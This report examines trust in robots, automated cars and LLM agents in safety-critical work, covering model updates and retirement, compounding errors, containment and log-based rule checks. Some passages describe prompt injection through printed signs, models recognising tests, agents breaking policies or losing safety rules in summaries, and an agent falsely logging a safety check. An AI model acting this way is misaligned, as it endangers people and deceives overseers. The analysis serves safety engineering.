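Repairing trust in an unreliable robot would create overtrust. Webb and Hunt expect team members to judge a robot's ability by watching or hearing about its work, but a rare failure may not occur during a short mission. The method therefore needs separate evidence of reliability, such as test results for the same conditions.

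Even when it is appropriate to repair trust, the results are uncertain, and no method has proved best overall. Research reviewed by Webb and Hunt suggests that apologies work better soon after a failure and that explanations work less well after a serious one.

Their main experimental support is a study they carried out with colleagues in 2024. Each of 22 participants worked with two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres. The rovers moved around the edge until the participant called one to help with a simulated search. An ultrasound system tracked everyone's movements, and participants rated their trust before and after the mission. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication with the rovers.

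Changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suspect the interruption damaged trust, which then made it harder for people and robots to coordinate. They suggest software could use synchronisation as an early sign of declining trust, even when the robot has made no obvious mistake.

The correlation does not establish that order of events, because the interruption could have reduced trust and disrupted movement separately. With only 22 people, the strength of the relationship is also uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.5, for example, would be consistent with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.76.

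In interviews, participants said that a robot that stayed nearby felt like part of the team, but that a nearby robot that did not respond frustrated them more. Software that treated closeness as a sign of trust could mistake that frustration for trust. Other signs are just as ambiguous, since an operator may stop overriding a robot because they trust it or because they are too busy to watch it.

The experiment tested one possible measure of trust, but not whether software could use it during a mission to choose a response, or whether this would make the team safer or more effective. The proposed trust models and post-mission review also still need such a test. Webb and Hunt call their framework an outline and acknowledge that its measurements need stronger evidence.

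### Is it safe to hand control to a person?

Giving humans more control reduces how much trust a task requires in the robot, but it also demands more of the human. Suppose an automated car fails to deal safely with 2% of the difficult situations it meets in fog, while an attentive driver would fail in 0.5% of them and a distracted driver in 5%. Handing over control would make failure less likely if the driver is attentive and more likely if the driver is distracted. The car therefore needs information about the driver as well as the road to decide whether to hand over.

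Very reliable automation can make drivers less ready to take over. They may rarely have to do so, and those who believe that the car can handle every dangerous situation may stop paying attention and perform worse as a result.

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never used such a system. Those whose training focused on the system's capabilities became overconfident and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when it disengaged unexpectedly. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 139 metres in five seconds.

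Many of the differences in understanding and confidence between the groups persisted after participants had driven the car, and some grew, so experience alone did not correct a misleading introduction. Misunderstanding is also a problem outside the laboratory. A British evidence review by the research organisation NatCen found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what assistance systems could do.

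*Do you trust me?* describes drivers who spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden experimenter helped control it. When a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved to avoid it, most drivers did not intervene. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, and they cite earlier work that links higher trust to slower takeovers. But they did not ask the drivers about their trust, and some drivers may have had no time to react. Leaving the manoeuvre to the car may also have been the right decision.

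Drivers make better decisions about whether to rely on automation when they have more time. In simulator experiments, their choices came close to the rational ones when they had more than about 3.5 seconds. With less time, they decided by intuition. Drivers also need time to move their hands and feet and steady the car, so these results don't show that a 3.5-second warning is safe. In another simulator experiment, with 24 participants, people reacted to a failure much faster after any kind of warning, and neither the type nor the complexity of the display made a measurable difference.

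A safe warning period has to suit slow drivers, not just average ones. Suppose a car gives six seconds' notice and drivers are ready in time in 95% of handovers. If 100,000 cars each hand over control 15 times a year, drivers will be late 75,000 times a year. The car needs a fallback for all of those cases, even though most might end harmlessly.

Workload creates a similar problem for people who supervise several machines. Suppose one operator looks after ten delivery drones, and each needs two minutes of help per hour. For any one drone, the other nine occupy the operator for 18 minutes per hour, so if calls come at random, a new call has about a 30% chance of waiting. If fog causes all ten drones to need help at once, the last one waits 18 minutes. A drone with ten minutes of battery left would have to land by itself before then, although a rover in an empty building could stand still for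 that long.

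## What changes when the AI is a general-purpose model?

Most of the systems described so far use a model trained for a single job. Engineers now also build on general-purpose models, such as large language models (LLMs), which can attempt almost any task described in words. An agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching a database, running a simulation and then sending a command. As with a minefield detector, accuracy can still vary with operating conditions. Engineers also usually rent the model from a supplier, steer it with written instructions and let it work through many steps, and each of these practices can change how far the system deserves trust.

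### When the supplier changes the model

An engineer who uses a hosted LLM sends each request to the supplier's computers, and the supplier decides which model answers and can change it. The best-known early evidence of this risk is a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li recount in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure even when the code was correct. The result therefore did not prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the change would still have broken any software that ran the answers directly.

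More recent changes went beyond formatting. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs in its service, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests meant for Claude Sonnet 4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

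Customers can cheaply check for unannounced changes to a hosted model. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a change in the model usually shifts those probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports the results of sending tiny hourly requests to 189 hosted models for more than four months. At six suppliers, this method detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per hosted model per year. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the model has got worse.

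Suppliers also retire models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates that 82% of open-source applications' switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of these applications were probably not in use, since the coders who checked a sample classed only 40% of the late switches as repairs to working products. In about 8% of these repairs the failure had been silent, as when an application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

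Longer notice was associated with fewer late switches. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of switches from its models were late, compared with 13% of switches from an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Makers of safety-critical products probably prepare better than the average open-source project, but they can't reinstall a retired model the way airlines reinstalled the A320's earlier software. They can avoid this problem by running a downloadable model on their own computers, if they are willing to maintain it.

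An update that raises average accuracy can still break cases that used to work. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 940. The update may have fixed 70 cases and broken 30, and those 30 could include every warning about an overdose. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single measurement, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would break.

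Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what their application needs, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that misses any of the limits. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a security test the next day. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but an LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance. If a prompt fails at random 7% of the time, there is about a 30% chance of at least one failure in five runs. By the rule of three, showing that a prompt fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 7,500 runs for all 25 prompts. A customer can block an update only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

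### Prompts, tools and tasks without a fixed boundary

The prompt, the written instruction given to the model, is part of the system's design, although anyone who can type can change it. It also affects how well the system works after the model is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested two prompts that asked models to judge whether a document answered a search query. For nearly every family of models, updates turned far more correct judgements into incorrect ones with one prompt than with the other. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first attempt to adapt its prompts to a new model, and later reduced this to a couple of weeks.

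The software around the model matters too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between OpenAI's chat website and its programming interface, although both supposedly offered the same model. An engineer who tests one can't assume the results apply to the other.

A model with tools can act on its mistakes. An LLM that misreads a request about a power grid may write a misleading paragraph, but an agent with access to the controls could disconnect a line. Tools and sensors also give outsiders a way to manipulate the model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Researchers have used printed signs to mislead driving systems based on models that interpret images and text.

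The operational design domain is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a single-purpose one. Engineers can limit a runway detector to certain distances, angles and weather, but a control-room operator can ask an assistant about anything. The FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, as MedTech Dive reported. Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

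### How errors build up over many steps

Errors build up over an agent's steps as they do over the roads of a minefield route. If each step fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of completing $T$ steps is

$$(1-\epsilon)^T.$$

An agent with a 1% failure rate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and a better model with a 0.1% rate has an even chance of completing about 693. But an even chance is far too low for most safety-critical work, and the better model reaches 99.9% reliability only on single-step tasks.

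Real agents do not follow the formula closely. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, while the formula predicted 33.0%. The researchers suggest that agents tend to persist in a mistake once they make it. That can't be the whole explanation, because long tasks were evidently harder from the start. Another model failed before finishing the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones.

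The number of steps is also a poor predictor of failure across different kinds of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body can fail after a few steps, while agents that use websites can handle the same number.

Some failures of general-purpose models do not occur in single-purpose ones. An agent on a long task may summarise its earlier notes to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that the summary can drop a safety rule from the start of the task, because the rule seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it. A maintenance agent might correctly avoid a locked-out machine all morning, then restart it in the afternoon because the summary left out the rule against doing so.

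### Agents in critical systems

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents in four engineering domains. It bases trustworthiness on resilience, so an agent deserves trust to the extent that it can anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances while staying within acceptable limits. A power-grid agent might anticipate an overload by simulating a command before issuing it, withstand the loss of a sensor, and recover from a bad command by reversing it. It might then adapt its plans to avoid repeating the mistake, although that change could need approval.

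In each domain, the survey locates the main danger at the point where a model's interpretation turns into an action:

| Domain | Where interpretation becomes action | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Power systems | A plan reaches the grid | Conventional software calculates voltages and power flows |
| Vehicles, robots and drones | A plan reaches the motors | A safety filter or simpler controller can override it |
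| High-performance computing | A suspected fault triggers a repair | The computer can return to a saved state |
| Communication networks | A spoken or written request becomes a network setting | Software first translates the request into a fixed format |

Al-Refai and colleagues found the same four gaps in every domain. Safety guarantees did not cover distribution shift or deliberate attacks. Researchers had no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness and seldom combined mathematical verification with runtime monitoring. Human oversight was inadequate. No domain had a systematic analysis, comparable to an operational design domain, of the conditions under which an agent's guarantees stop holding.

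One benchmark in the survey shows why task success is not enough. Agents doing office work on websites completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a company policy, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

The survey finds that the best systems in every domain limit the agent's authority. This finding is based partly on conventional techniques that do not use an LLM, such as saving a computer's state so that it can recover from a crash, and it does not come from a comparison of accident rates.

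Zheng and colleagues take a similar position in their research agenda for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They want general-purpose models to assist with perception and planning but not control the machine directly. A model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions and uncertainties, and conventional software would reason about that description. The model would also have to report "unknown" when conditions fell outside its stated assumptions. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but even a fully verified planner can hit a pedestrian if the description omits them.

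### Four ways organisations establish trust

The interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* looked at what organisations do in practice. Research teams in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including defence, car safety, banking and government. They used a shared set of open questions, labelled themes in the transcripts and compared their interpretations. LLMs helped to summarise the interviews, and the researchers checked the summaries. They identified four ways of establishing trust, which organisations often combine:

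| Kind of trust | What it rests on | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Results and feedback in use | Bank staff approve the AI's suggestions | Feedback may come too late |
| Engineering | Risk analysis and staged tests | A team divides an underwater vehicle's mission into about 250 parts | Test methods lag behind the technology |
| Statistical | An agreed margin of error, with monitoring for drift | A defence system retries until its answer is good enough | Customers struggle to define "good enough" |
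| Containment | Restrictions around an untrusted model | A government service hides personal data from the model | Extra infrastructure is expensive |

In the underwater project, engineers skipped a stage when they gave the vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle then went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown.

A software architect working on driver assistance described a target of one failure in 100 million hours and said of the field, "We don't have trustworthiness at all". Supporting that target with operating experience alone would take 300 million failure-free hours. A million cars driven for an hour a day would need about ten months to accumulate them. Kim cites estimates that suppliers now replace a model after 6 to 12 months, so the model might already have been replaced by the time the evidence was complete.

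The study shows how experienced people explain their decisions, but not which approach prevents more failures. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. Many of the interviews were about AI that helps write software, where people can review the output before anyone relies on it.

### Comparing events with records and rules

Containment works better if somebody can tell when an agent has broken a rule. Fettke and Reisig's "continuous trust" method detects violations by comparing event records with a formal model of what is permitted. In their example of a refund department, staff may not decide their own claims.

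Suppose Bob, an employee, asks for a refund on a hat. The department assigns the claim to Eve, as the model allows, but she hands it over to Bob, who is normally allowed to decide claims about hats. A check when the claim arrived would have found nothing wrong, but a continuous check compares each new record with the model, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the log shows the handover, before Bob pays himself.

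The comparison is only as good as the log:

| What happened | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eve decided Bob's claim | Eve decided it | Correctly accepted |
| Bob decided his own claim | Bob decided it | Violation found |
| Bob decided his own claim | No decision | The claim looks unfinished |
| Bob decided his own claim with Eve's password | Eve decided it | Violation missed |
| Eve decided Bob's claim | Bob decided it | False alarm |

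Fettke and Reisig recognise that records can be missing or wrong, but in their example they assume that observers see every violation. A rule that each claim must eventually receive a decision would help detect a missing record, but only after a delay, because at first the claim looks like any other that is still waiting.

The weakness is worse if an agent writes its own log. It might record that it ran a safety check when it did not, and the false record would match the permitted process. The database or machine that carries out each action should therefore keep a separate record that the agent can't edit. Al-Refai and colleagues found that current systems typically log only fragments of the path from request to action. There are no experimental results for continuous trust yet.

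### What regulators have approved

The US FDA has cleared at least one system that includes an LLM for a safety-critical purpose. UpDoc, an app cleared in December 2025, helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and a wrong dose could kill. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software with LLMs that interact with patients.

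The clearance is very narrow. Patients can report their blood glucose by voice or chat, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan that their doctor has set, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention, according to the FDA's clearance documents (2025). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not contain the words "language model".

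This design protects patients if the LLM makes up a dose, but it may not protect them if the LLM records a reading incorrectly. If a patient says "90" and the app records "190", the algorithm could work correctly and still calculate a dangerous dose. Asking the patient to confirm each reading would reduce that risk.

UpDoc's predetermined change control plan covers six kinds of change, including adding languages, insulin products and ways to enter data. Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Replacing the language model is not one of the six, so the company would have to judge whether a replacement needs a new application.

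Other medical uses are at an earlier stage. Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that a model that drafts chest X-ray reports received the designation in March 2026. The designation can speed up a review but does not permit sale. In aviation, the draft joint standard for learned components covers only models trained on labelled examples, which leaves out how developers train most LLMs.

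In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists the risks the agency raised, including unclear limits on a device's intended use and poor visibility into models from outside suppliers. The discussion paper creates no new requirements, so a device maker still has to work out for itself how to detect a supplier's unannounced update.
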